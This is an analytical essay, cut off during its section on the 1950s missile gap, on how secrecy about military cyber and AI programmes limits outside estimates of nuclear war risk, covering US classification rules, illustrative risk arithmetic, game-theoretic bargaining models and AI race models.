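# Secrecy in military cyber and AI programmes and outside estimates of the risk to strategic stability

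## What outside analysts try to estimate, and what is kept secret

Nuclear-armed states run military cyber programmes, which develop ways to spy on or disable an opponent's computers, and military AI programmes, which apply machine learning to jobs such as sorting intelligence and spotting missile launches. These states keep most details of the programmes secret. Either technology could affect whether a crisis between such states ends in nuclear war. Much of the public writing on that danger comes from outside analysts, who assess military risk without access to classified information. They work at universities, think tanks and newspapers, and they draw on audits, budget lines, redacted documents, leaks, war games and old archives.

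Outside analysts study strategic stability, a condition in which no nuclear-armed state has a strong reason to strike first or to race for a decisive advantage. Definitions vary. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, centres his on first-strike stability, meaning that neither side feels pressure to attack pre-emptively, even in a crisis, so any war would be a deliberate choice. The *Introduction* to the journal roundtable in which his essay appeared emphasises mutual deterrence, in which rivals have no rational incentive to escalate to nuclear use. Neither of these definitions mentions arms racing, but the broader one given first includes it because the fear of being overtaken in a race can make an early strike look attractive.

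Stability in this sense depends largely on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. A state that is sure it could retaliate can wait to see whether an ambiguous warning is real. Horowitz argues that the surer states are of their second strike, the less likely they are to hand dangerous tasks to AI.

To retaliate, a state must also detect the attack and get an order to its forces. The people, sensors, computers and links that it uses to detect nuclear attacks and give nuclear orders are called nuclear command and control. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on the American network cites an estimate of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Radars and infrared satellites watch for launches, while hardened communications satellites and relay aircraft carry orders to bombers, submarines and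 missile silos. Before reporting an attack to the President, the warning system draws on two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as a radar and an infrared satellite, a practice called dual phenomenology. Some sensors and links also serve conventional forces, so a state that attacks them for conventional reasons may appear to be preparing a nuclear strike.

Most research examines one danger at a time, but policy-makers deciding how much caution is warranted need to know the aggregate risk, which is the total probability of a nuclear or great-power war from all pathways, including their interactions. Secrecy impairs estimates of this total the most, because uncertainty about any large component makes the total at least as uncertain.

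### The American system of secrecy

The United States publishes its rules on secrecy, so its system is comparatively easy to describe. President Barack Obama's executive order *Classified National Security Information* lets officials classify information at three levels, according to the harm they could reasonably expect from its disclosure: damage to national security for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. The eligible subjects include the "vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems", which covers both an offensive cyber tool and a list of flaws in the government's own networks. Officials may also classify a compilation of individually unclassified facts if the combination reveals something new. Outside analysts mostly work by combining unclassified facts, but the order applies only to information that the government owns, produces or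 controls.

Officials normally schedule documents for declassification after ten years, or up to 25 years for more sensitive material, and some exemptions run longer. A document classified in 2026 would be due for declassification between 2036 and 2051 if no exemption applied.

To read classified information, a person must have passed an eligibility check, signed a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know that particular information, so a security clearance alone is not enough. Where officials judge these controls too weak, a few of the most senior among them may create a special access programme, which adds restrictions and keeps the number of people with access small. The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank that follows government secrecy, distinguishes acknowledged programmes, whose existence officials may admit, from unacknowledged ones, whose existence is itself classified.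 The most sensitive are waived programmes, which are exempt from the normal duty to notify Congress. Intelligence agencies have an equivalent called the controlled access programme, and according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlled Access Programs of the Intelligence Community*, the existence of some of these is known only to people with access.

Controlled unclassified information ranks below the classified levels but is not freely available. The National Archives' *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* defines it as information that the government, or someone acting for it, creates or possesses and that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits an agency to protect.

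Under these rules, even officials within the executive branch can see only the classified information they need for their work. When the office that oversees classification inspects a special access programme, the agency head may limit access to that office's director and one colleague, or to the director alone.

Congress gets access through its committees on armed services, appropriations and intelligence. The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* requires the Defense Department to notify the defence committees 30 days before it starts a special access programme. The department also had to send them annual reports until December 2021, according to an editorial note in the Code. When the Secretary of Defense waives a reporting requirement, the details go only to the chairman and the senior minority member of each committee, eight people by the Federation of American Scientists' count. The U.S.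 Code's *Notification requirements for sensitive military cyber operations* requires the Secretary to notify the defence committees within 48 hours of such an operation, and Title 10 sets the same deadline for the use of a cyber weapon, but both rules exempt covert action.

The U.S. Code's *Programs managed under alternative compensatory control measures*, a section on another class of restricted programme, however, bars the Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence from acting to limit the defence committees' access to classified programmes within their jurisdiction. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on classified funding raised the question of how much time and access members and their staff would need to review all these programmes. It found that $89.9 billion was requested for classified programmes in fiscal year 2025, or 10.6% of the department's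 discretionary request, and warned that the figure may miss programmes that the budget documents do not label as classified.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress, can see information that it cannot publish. The Intercept (2018) reported that, after the GAO's 2018 audit of cybersecurity in weapon systems, a GAO official would not comment on whether the auditors had found vulnerabilities in nuclear weapon systems, because of classification. American agencies decide what to release to allies under the law and the President's directions. Contractors build and maintain many of the systems and hold protected information on their own computers, for which federal regulations impose specific cybersecurity requirements, according to the GAO.

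Some of the information that is not kept secret is useful. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) draws fifteen key points about missile warning from an instruction that US Strategic Command released, with parts blacked out, after a freedom of information request.

### Why software is harder to assess than missiles

An analyst can start to estimate the size of a missile force by counting silos and submarines, which satellites can photograph in the open or in port. Flight tests show roughly how far a missile can travel. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and that existing assessments of what AI can do are imprecise and often wrong. A trained model or a piece of attack code is a file, which takes up no visible space and which its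 owner can copy in moments.

Knowing that an intrusion tool exists would tell an analyst little about its performance, which depends on the target. A missile accurate enough to destroy one silo can probably destroy another of the same design, but an intrusion tool written for one version of a program may do nothing against the next. Even with the complete tool, an analyst would still need a description of the opponent's network, which the opponent also keeps secret. Cost is a poor guide as well. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) cites earlier work in which cost estimates for offensive cyber operations differed by a factor of a million.

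Many of the most valuable cyber tools exploit a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it. Once the defender learns of the flaw, a software update can make the tool worthless. Such tools are therefore clandestine capabilities, meaning military capabilities that lose much of their value once the adversary knows of them. A government can display a missile in public and still have it afterwards, but demonstrating a zero-day can lead the defender to fix the flaw. The cases that become public are therefore a poor sample. According to the *Introduction*, cyberattacks come to light only sporadically, presumably when their effects are spectacular, so the known cases probably differ from routine activity.

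Horowitz points out that developers of a launch-detection algorithm would have to train it on simulated data, because there is no large record of real nuclear attacks. Even with full access to such a model, analysts would be uncertain of its error rate in a real crisis. Commercial AI is easier to examine because outsiders can test released models, but some of the evidence is becoming harder to obtain. In June 2026, President Donald Trump's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* directed agencies to build a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models, with results to go to developers and researchers "as appropriate".

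### The main pathways to war

Outside analysts mostly worry about four pathways. One is intrusion into nuclear command and control, which could let an attacker cut leaders off from their forces or corrupt the information they rely on. Rendall and colleagues add that if one side does not know its systems have been compromised in this way, both sides might enter a confrontation expecting to win.

AI errors in warning or intelligence are another risk. A system could report an attack that is not happening, and operators who have learned to trust it might not look for the mistake. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) describes a workshop whose participants understood that AI was already used in early warning and signals processing, though the American systems in question largely use older, rule-based methods.

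AI-aided tracking threatens a state's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Drones, seabed sensors and software that combines their data might let one state follow another's missile submarines and mobile launchers. A state that expects to lose these weapons has a reason to use them early.

The last pathway is faster decisions. If conventional war speeds up, leaders may fear losing before they have time to think, so they may plan to launch on warning or give commanders advance authority to fire. Some workshop participants feared that AI bought to give leaders more time would leave them with less, because getting analysis quickly encourages leaders to decide quickly.

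None of these is settled. On tracking, Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could defeat it even if superintelligent machines were helping. They reply that an unjustified fear of a first strike could still make states quick to fire. Horowitz objects more generally that many of the arguments assume militaries will be careless with the weapons they guard most closely, whereas militaries want systems that work, test them strictly, and serve leaders who dislike having their options limited. That seems a fair objection to concerns about fully automated warning, but it has less force against concerns about intrusion, which the targeted state does not choose.

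### Adding the pathways together

A small calculation shows what secrecy does to the total. Every number in it is invented. Suppose that one documented pathway carries a yearly risk of war of between 0.1% and 0.3%, and that each of two secret pathways carries between 0.01% and 1%. If the three are independent, i.e., if the outcome on one gives no information about the others, the chance that at least one leads to war in a given year is

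P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)

where each p is the yearly risk on one pathway. Putting in the lowest values gives about 0.12%, and the highest about 2.3%. Suppose next that years of good research fix the documented pathway at exactly 0.2%. The range for the total hardly moves. If the analyst could instead learn that each secret pathway stood at 0.1%, most of the range would disappear.

| What the analyst knows (invented figures) | Lowest total per year | Highest total per year |
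|---|---|---|
| Only the three ranges | 0.12% | 2.3% |
| Documented pathway is exactly 0.2% | 0.22% | 2.2% |
| Each secret pathway is exactly 0.1% | 0.30% | 0.50% |

Exact knowledge of the two secret pathways would remove about nine tenths of the spread, compared with about a tenth for the documented pathway. This is because the range for each secret pathway spans a factor of 100. The secret pathways are not necessarily the larger danger, since the documented pathway supplies most of the total at the low end of the first row. If nothing changed for a decade, the risk at the two ends of that row would accumulate to about 1.2% and 21%. The formula also omits any pathway so secret that no analyst has thought of it.

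The formula also assumes that the pathways are independent, but a political crisis or a flaw in software that several systems use can strain every pathway at once. Such a shared cause does not always raise the total risk. Two pathways with a 1% risk each combine to 1.99% if they are independent, but to only 1% if the same events set off both, because both pathways would then lead to the same wars.

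Studying components separately can understate the risk when safety depends on two of them not failing together. Dual phenomenology, which checks for an attack with two different kinds of sensor, is an example. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a radar and a satellite each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm during a crisis. If the errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong together is 1 in a million. If an intruder also has a 1 in 10,000 chance of corrupting a program that handles both feeds, the chance of a double false alarm rises about a hundredfold, and an analyst who had studied each sensor separately would have missed it. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, and the internet's exposure to such failures is among the 48 propositions about cyber conflict that Lohn takes from Jason Healey, Robert Jervis and Divyam Nandrajog.

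The analyst's errors in estimating two secret risks can also share a cause. Suppose each risk has a one in ten chance of being near the top of its range. If the risks depend on unrelated facts, the chance that both are near the top is one in 100. If they depend on the same hidden fact, such as whether an adversary is already inside the warning network, the chance is one in ten, and the analyst should give that outcome ten times as much weight.

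### What outsiders, rivals and managers do not know

Classification explains only part of this uncertainty. Some of the information outsiders lack is in government files, and may become public through a leak, an audit or declassification after 25 years. The Federation of American Scientists' workshop report describes AI in nuclear command as poorly understood outside "very narrow communities", which implies that people inside those communities understand it better.

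A foreign intelligence service may know far more about a rival's programme than outside analysts do, or may be confident of something false. A state's ignorance about its rival can also cause the war that analysts are trying to predict, which an analyst's own ignorance ordinarily cannot. Workshop participants thought states might assume the worst of one another, for example that an adversary had connected its early-warning system to automatic launch, and such misreadings could drive escalation even if no such link existed.

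A third gap is that the programmes' own managers do not fully understand their systems. Security Today's *DOD Weapon Systems Vulnerable to Cyber Threats, GAO Reports* (2018) quotes a GAO audit as saying that the vulnerabilities known to the Defense Department "likely represent a fraction" of the total because of limits on testing. FedScoop reported a similar GAO finding that the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American warhead stockpile, and its contractors lacked a full understanding of their own cybersecurity. On AI, the workshop's 30 attendees, some of them from the executive branch, knew of no agreed metrics for judging a proposal to put it into nuclear command. Horowitz attributes the shortage of evidence to the early stage of AI's integration into nuclear forces and does not mention secrecy as a reason. If he is right, declassifying everything would still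 leave much of the question open.

An intruder with a zero-day knows something about a network that its managers do not. Need-to-know rules may even widen the gap in the managers' knowledge, since an engineer who could recognise one flaw in two programmes may have access to only one of them. Testing is the obvious remedy, and Congress has directed the Defense Department to assess the cyber resilience of nuclear command and control every year and to arrange an independent review of the risk of unauthorised or inadvertent nuclear use. Such work can make the arsenal safer and its managers better informed even if the department publishes none of the results, but outside analysts' range of estimates would then stay as wide as before.

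## Game theory: why states hide capabilities and when hiding leads to war

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose outcomes depend on what other people decide. Political scientists use it to work out how rational governments would behave around a military secret, and they can do so without access to real secrets by assuming one. Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, built such a model partly because, they say, most states conceal or exaggerate their military power, so the historical record is uneven and prone to sampling bias (CSIS study, copy posted by The Republic of Agora, 2024).

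### Why rational states fight

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why two governments would fight when both could avoid the damage by settling beforehand. Suppose that A and B dispute something worth 1, that A would win a war with probability p, and that war would do damage worth a to A and b to B. A then expects p − a from fighting, and B expects 1 − p − b. Both are better off with any peaceful division that gives A more than p − a but less than p + b, and Fearon calls these divisions the bargaining range. Its width is a + b, so it exists whenever war does any damage, provided that the states can divide what they are disputing and that neither likes gambling for its own sake.

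States can miss this range because of private information, meaning something one side knows about itself and the other does not. If each is sure that it would win, no division satisfies both. Fearon pointed out that ignorance alone cannot explain this, since the two sides could share what they know and then settle. But each also gains from lying, because a weak state gets a better deal if its rival thinks it is strong. The rival therefore discounts whatever it says. In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister warned Germany that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders had expected some bluster from St Petersburg, and the warning hardly changed their minds.

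A state may also hide strength. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders thought they could almost certainly defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew more than Russia did about the recently reformed Japanese army. The Russians would have had no reason to believe a general announcement of Japanese strength, and a detailed one would have helped them prepare. Fearon conceded that nobody had yet worked out the theory of this kind of concealment.

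Lindsey (2015), in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War*, objects that soldiers and leaders have found many ways to reveal their capabilities credibly without losing much. This is more plausible for a new gun or a well-drilled army, which an observer can watch in use, than for a zero-day.

### A bargaining example with a secret exploit

In this example with invented numbers, states A and B dispute a prize worth 1, and war would reduce each state's payoff by 0.1. A would win with probability 0.5, or 0.7 if it has a secret exploit for B's air-defence network. War is therefore worth 0.4 to A without the exploit and 0.6 with it. B does not know whether A has the exploit and makes one final offer.

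If B offers 0.6, A accepts in either case and B keeps 0.4. If B offers 0.4, A accepts only if it has no exploit, and B keeps 0.6. If A does have one, it fights, and B can expect only 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. Where q is the probability that B assigns to the exploit, the low offer is worth

0.6(1 − q) + 0.2q = 0.6 − 0.4q

to B. This is more than 0.4 whenever q is below one half. At q = 0.3 the low offer is worth 0.48, so B makes it, and if B has judged the probability correctly, war follows 30% of the time.

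If A told B about the exploit without proof, B would have no reason to believe the claim, because even without an exploit A would say the same to raise its share from 0.4 to 0.6. If A proved the claim by showing the code, B would patch the flaw, A's chance of winning would fall back to 0.5, and B would offer 0.4. A therefore keeps the exploit secret, because it expects 0.6 from fighting with it and only 0.4 from revealing it.

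The result depends on the size of the secret and the cost of war. If the exploit adds d to A's chance of winning, B gambles only when q/(1 − q) is less than d divided by the combined cost of war. At q = 0.3 that requires a d of about 0.09 or more; for a smaller secret, B would concede slightly more than necessary to avoid the risk of war. A costlier war makes B less willing to gamble. At a cost of 0.3 to each side, B would gamble only if it put the chance of an exploit below 25%. Taylor (2024), in *Peace in the Face of Uncertainty*, found that uncertainty had a similar effect in a model of a government facing an opposing group of unknown strength. The government guarantees peace when its uncertainty is low and accepts a risk of fighting when it is high.

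Uncertainty can also make states careful. *How Uncertainty about War Outcomes Affects War Onset* proposes that states are, on average, more prudent when they are less sure how a war would turn out. That uncertainty comes from chance events in the fighting, which neither side can foresee, whereas B is uncertain about a fact that A knows. The two findings are therefore compatible, but together they imply that more uncertainty has no single effect on the risk of war.

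Even a perfect estimate of B's uncertainty would not identify which crises end in war. Erik Gartzke made this point in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999), arguing against Fearon that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. Gartzke wrote that explaining why a particular crisis led to war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. In the example, an observer who knows everything B knows can only say that the chance of war is 30%.

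### Uncertainty that states create themselves

The discussion above assumed that B had doubts about the exploit. In *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, Meirowitz and Sartori (2008) asked where such doubt comes from. In their models, two states start with no private information, invest in military capacity, and then bargain. Each has an incentive to keep its rival uncertain about how much it has invested, even though this uncertainty creates a risk of war.

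The bargaining example works this way if A must first decide whether to buy the exploit, for 0.05, and B cannot see the purchase. If B were sure that A had bought it, B would offer 0.6, and A would have done better to collect the 0.6 without buying. If B were sure that A had not bought it, B would offer 0.4, and A would gain by buying the exploit and fighting. B therefore cannot be sure either way, and both sides have to be unpredictable. A buys half of the time, and B offers 0.6 three quarters of the time. War follows when A has bought the exploit and B offers only 0.4, which happens 0.5 × 0.25 = 12.5% of the time. A averages 0.55. If B could watch A's purchases and patch each flaw at once, A would get only 0.4, so A has good reason to hide its purchases.

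*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) cites a model by Andrew Kydd in which states that others see as relatively weak tend to arm in private. If real states behave this way, outside analysts are most likely to underestimate the programmes of the states they already rate lowest.

Openness would remove this danger in some models. Monteiro's *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* summarises a model he built with Alexandre Debs, in which a state considers a military investment that would quickly make it much stronger. If its rivals could see the decision perfectly, they would attack before the investment took effect. The state knows this, so it would not invest and there would be no war. Preventive war happens only if the rivals are unsure what the state has decided.

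Fearon's account of preventive war is less hopeful, because the rising state grows stronger whatever it decides. Suppose the prize is worth 1 every year, both sides value each year's prize at 0.9 of the previous year's, and the chance that A, the rising state, wins a war goes from 0.5 this year to 0.9 next year. War now is worth 4 to B, which is half of a stream of prizes worth 10, minus a cost of 1. The most that A can offer B to avoid war is the whole of this year's prize, worth 1, because next year A will be strong enough to demand everything and cannot commit now to demanding less. B therefore attacks even though both sides know all this, which Fearon calls a commitment problem. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that commitment problems, more than private information, could lead to a pre-emptive war as one state approaches superintelligent AI.

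An advantage to striking first can also narrow the bargaining range, even when nothing is secret. In the example of the one-off prize, suppose the exploit raises A's chance of winning to 0.7 only if A attacks first. B must then give A at least 0.6 to keep it from attacking, but B would rather attack than give more than 0.6. The bargaining range is therefore a single point. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause wars by themselves. He thinks it more plausible that they narrow the range and so make the other causes harder to manage.

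Openness therefore helps most when the shift in power results from a choice that rivals can observe in time. It must also be safe for the state to let them observe it. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have studied how monitoring good enough to catch cheating can expose a state to attack.

### Hidden intrusions in a nuclear crisis

The bargaining example no longer works if war is damaging enough. If war does damage worth 1 to each side, A would accept getting nothing rather than fight, with or without the exploit. Strategists therefore usually describe nuclear crises as brinkmanship, in which each side raises the danger and hopes that the other will back down. The standard model is the game of Chicken, named after a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other to see who will swerve.

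Gartzke and Lindsay's *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (2016; published in the *Journal of Cybersecurity* in 2017) considers how a secret cyberattack on nuclear command and control would affect a nuclear crisis. They argue that nuclear weapons lose unusually little from disclosure. An enemy who knows how many missiles a state has still cannot stop all of them, so the state can display its arsenal, and both sides can see that war would be a disaster. Cyber operations lose a great deal from disclosure. Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment, took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and defenders patched the flaws it exploited within weeks of its discovery. A threat detailed enough to convince the target also tells it what to fix, which Gartzke and Lindsay call the cyber commitment problem.

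Suppose that A has secretly disabled part of B's nuclear command and control. A knows that it need not back down, but it cannot say why without losing the advantage, so B goes on relying on a deterrent that may no longer work. In a simple version of Chicken, B gets 1 for winning the dispute, −1 for backing down and −10 for war, and A stands firm only if it has got into B's network. If q is the probability that A has done so, B's expected payoff from standing firm is (1 − q) − 10q, which is better than −1 whenever q is below about 18%. If B puts the chance of an intrusion at 10% and is right, it stands firm and war follows one time in ten. This version exaggerates the danger because it treats war as certain when both sides stand firm.

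Gartzke and Lindsay sorted crises by whether the attacker has broken into the target's systems, whether the target has noticed, and whether the target can repair the damage in time. They did not calculate probabilities.

| What the target knows and can do | Attacker has not got in | Attacker has got in |
|---|---|---|
| Detects nothing | Stable deterrence | Heightened risk of war |
| Detects an intrusion, cannot repair it | Attacker can bluff, or target may rush to fire | Attacker can coerce, or target may rush to fire |
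| Detects an intrusion and repairs it | Rising hostility | Rising hostility |

Earlier writers mostly worried about the middle row, where a target that sees its warning network failing might launch while it still can. Such escalation is called inadvertent when a state does not expect its act to be seen as escalatory. Gartzke and Lindsay consider an undetected intrusion more dangerous, because a target that does not find the damage has no reason to compromise, as it might if it concluded that it was weaker than it thought. They think the risk is greatest between a strong state and a weaker one, such as the United States and North Korea, because the strong state is likely to get in and the weak one is unlikely to notice.

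The argument holds only if an attacker can get into the enemy's command systems and would lose that ability by disclosing it. As evidence of access, Gartzke and Lindsay rely partly on CANOPY WING, an alleged American programme of the 1980s to disrupt Soviet command. According to documents that an East German intelligence officer obtained, the programme included computer-simulated voices to give Soviet forces false orders. Even if the documents are accurate, they are evidence of interest in such attacks, not of success. In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, Lindsay (2019) later wrote that most nuclear-armed states have some ability to penetrate nuclear command and control, but noted that remote access is operationally difficult to gain.

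Gartzke and Lindsay list several exceptions to the secrecy condition too. An attacker with several routes into a network, or with implants in hardware that the target cannot quickly replace, could reveal one intrusion and still use it as a threat. A reputation for skill may also deter rivals without any specific disclosure, and they think the exposure of Stuxnet probably gave the United States some deterrent benefit of this kind. Overall, they expect cyber operations to slightly increase the risk of nuclear war, which they describe as minuscule, but they give no figures for the risk or the increase.

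Later researchers have tried to make the argument more precise. *A Game Theoretic Model of Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, adapts the game of Chicken and describes this as a first step towards fuller models. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* uses war games to study how decision-makers behave.

### When states reveal what they have

Governments sometimes disclose secret capabilities on purpose. In 2016 the American deputy defence secretary, Robert Work, said, "We will reveal for deterrence, and we will conceal for war-fighting advantage." Green and Long (2019), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, argue that disclosure can benefit a state during a long peacetime competition, when it has years to gain politically from looking strong. They argue that the choice depends largely on the capability's uniqueness (how hard it would be to replace) and on how well the adversary is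 likely to respond with countermeasures. States tend to reveal capabilities that they could replace and that the adversary would struggle to counter.

An earlier essay, *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long 2017), gives examples from both ends of this scale. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet air-defence conversations to show that Moscow was lying. The United States had other ways to listen, and the Soviet air-defence forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul of their communications. CANOPY WING, by contrast, seems to have exploited vulnerabilities that the Soviet Union could have fixed fairly easily, so concealment was the obvious choice.

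Submarine tracking, the main case in the 2019 article, shows how much a state can lose when a capability is disclosed. The United States was highly successful at following Soviet missile submarines in the 1960s and kept this secret. A spy ring eventually told the Soviet Union, and the United States needed years to regain part of the capability. Its intentions had been much less secret. The Center for Naval Analyses' *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security, 1970 to 1985* (1986) concluded that a reasonable analyst could infer from official American statements that Soviet missile submarines were targets. An outside analyst could thus have learnt the American navy's aims from public sources, but not how capable it was of achieving them.

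A state can also reveal the effect of a weapon while hiding how it works. According to Green and Long, the United States apparently did this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, letting the Soviet Union learn that the technology worked while feeding it misleading technical information. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system for countering stealth. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* examines this and other cases, including the B-1 and B-2 bombers. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, also distinguishes between revealing a weapon's effect and revealing how it works, and adds that total secrecy has a military drawback, since forces that never practise with a weapon in realistic conditions may use it badly.

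*Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020), a correspondence about the 2019 article, raises another danger of revealing a capability, that others will acquire the technology. This seems especially serious for software, because a rival that obtains a working exploit can copy it and use it on anyone who has not installed the patch, whereas one that learns how stealth works must still build an aircraft.

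States can also benefit from revealing a secret capability in a crisis, according to CSIS researchers Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu. *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, their paper, gives three reasons a state might do so: to substitute for direct military action, to reduce the risk in a brinkmanship crisis, and to compensate for weakness on the battlefield. The bargaining example can produce a similar result if B needs a month to patch the flaw and the crisis will be over in a week. A can then prove that it has the exploit, B will offer 0.6, and there is no war. The CSIS findings and the cyber commitment problem may therefore disagree less than they appear to, since much depends on how quickly the target can respond.

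These incentives create selection bias for outside analysts, because the capabilities they can observe differ systematically from those they cannot. If Green and Long are right, states mostly disclose capabilities that are replaceable or hard to counter. Few zero-days are hard to counter, so a state would normally reveal one only if it had others in reserve. Voluntary disclosures are therefore likely to understate the number of fragile capabilities. They can also overstate fighting power. Holmes recalls the strategist Edward Luttwak's observation that Cold War Soviet warships, with their missiles and guns in plain view, looked more formidable than American ships that were superior.

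### Does openness make a technology race safer?

States that race to build a new technology may neglect safety, and how much they neglect it depends partly on what they know about each other's progress. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, each competitor has some level of capability and can perform better by taking fewer safety precautions. The best performer always wins, but it may cause a disaster if it has neglected safety. When enmity is high, the race is more dangerous if competitors know each other's capabilities than if each knows only its own.

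Emery-Xu and colleagues wanted to know whether this result depended on the assumption that the best performer always wins. In their model, each of two states has a capability x and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that the technology works without disaster if that state wins. Safety slows the work, so performance is k = x − s. A state that wins without a disaster gets 1, and a disaster gives both states 0. If the rival wins without a disaster, the state gets 1 − η, where η stands for enmity and ranges from just above 0 to 1. The probability that state i beats state j follows a logistic contest function:

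P(i wins) = e^(m·kᵢ) / (e^(m·kᵢ) + e^(m·kⱼ))

The number m measures how decisive the race is. At m = 0 the winner is random, and as m grows the better performer becomes almost certain to win.

The main simulations of Emery-Xu and colleagues set η at 0.9. At that value, two equally capable states that are both fully safe each expect a payoff of 0.55. If one cuts its safety to 0.8, it gains a performance lead of 0.2.

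| Decisiveness m | Chance that a lead of 0.2 wins | What the corner-cutting state expects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 0.48 |
| 6 | 77% | 0.64 |
| 10 | 88% | 0.72 |

At m = 1, neither state cuts safety, because the extra chance of winning does not make up for the extra risk of disaster. At m = 10, the extra chance of winning more than makes up for that risk, so both states are tempted to cut. If both cut safety to 0.8, neither gains an advantage and each expects a payoff of only 0.44. They would then keep cutting until safety reached about 0.22, the model's equilibrium for two equal states that know they are equal. At that level, disaster follows 78% of the time.

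Emery-Xu and colleagues compared three scenarios. In the first, neither state knows its own capability or its rival's. In the second, each state knows only its own, which the researchers consider closest to real races between secretive states. In the third, both capabilities are public. The first scenario is always at least as safe as the second, because a state that does not know whether it is ahead or behind has little reason to take risks.

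When capabilities are made public, states that learn they are far apart compete less, but states that learn they are close cut safety sharply. When capabilities are private, most of the danger comes from weak states, which cut corners because they expect to be behind. The effect on close rivals outweighs the benefits of openness only in very decisive races, where m is high. In the main simulation, public information was safer than private information below about m = 6 and riskier above it. *Racing to the Precipice* models the limiting case in which m is infinite, so its warning about openness depends on how it decides the winner.

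Decisiveness can change during a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that in 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from 44 tons to one pound, and scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the path to a bomb was much clearer, and so was the value of extra effort. In their account, openness would have helped early in the project but been dangerous near its end. They also apply the model to the space race and to South Africa's secret nuclear programme, but these cases only illustrate the theory, because the researchers did not estimate m or η for any of them and so did not test it.

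Their conclusions assume that both states know how decisive the race is and that neither can choose to disclose, hide or spy. Disclosure also does no military harm in the model, so the model fits research progress better than a zero-day. In another model they discuss, by Eoghan Stafford and colleagues, a wider gap between the competitors raises the risk when enmity is high, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that bitter rivals are safer once they know they are far apart. The disaster in all these models is an accident with the technology, such as a dangerous AI system or an escaped pathogen. The models may help explain why a state would field an AI warning system before testing it properly, but they do not include the war that might follow.

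### The numbers that none of the models supplies

To calculate the probability of war in the bargaining example, an outside analyst would need to know two secrets, what A has and what B believes. If B puts the chance of an exploit at 30% but the true figure is 60%, B still makes the low offer and war follows 60% of the time. Even when B is roughly right, a small error about B's belief can greatly change the estimate. If B's belief is just below 50%, B makes the low offer and the risk of war is nearly 50%, but if it is just above 50%, B offers enough to avoid war and the risk is zero. An analyst who knows only that B is roughly right and that B's belief lies between 40% and 60% can therefore conclude only that the probability of war is either zero or between 40% and 50%.

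The race models need a value for m, which Emery-Xu and colleagues admit is difficult to quantify. They suggest looking at how confident governments and scientists sound about future progress. But frank assessments of a secret programme are likely to be secret too, and public ones may be part of the bluffing that Fearon described.

None of the models includes how often crises occur. A 10% chance of war in each crisis means about 1% a year if there is one crisis a decade, and about 10% a year if there is one every year. The models also assume that a state knows which of its capabilities work, although a tool may have stopped working without its owner's knowledge. If A wrongly believes that its exploit still works, it will refuse B's offer of 0.4 and fight a war that neither side would have chosen if it had known the exploit had failed.

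## Declassified history: past estimates compared with what was true

Game-theoretic models of war depend on facts that governments keep secret. Some of those facts about Cold War programmes later became public, so researchers can compare estimates made at the time with what was true. Four well-documented cases are Soviet: the intercontinental missiles of around 1960, the biological weapons programme, a semi-automatic nuclear retaliation system called Perimeter, and a computer model that the KGB built to warn of an American attack.

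### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a weapon that could reach the United States. American intelligence agencies soon suspected a crash programme to build them. In February 1959 the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, claimed that his country was mass-producing the missiles. CIA analysts accepted this as fact in a paper that June, according to Parkinson and Potter's *Closing the Missile Gap* (1975), a CIA history.

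People outside the agencies heard much the same. Defense Secretary Neil McElroy told Congress in 1959 that the Soviet Union could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. Air Force generals said publicly that a Soviet strike could destroy America's retaliatory forces, and influential senators, including John Kennedy, supported them. The columnist Joseph Alsop promoted the idea of a missile gap.

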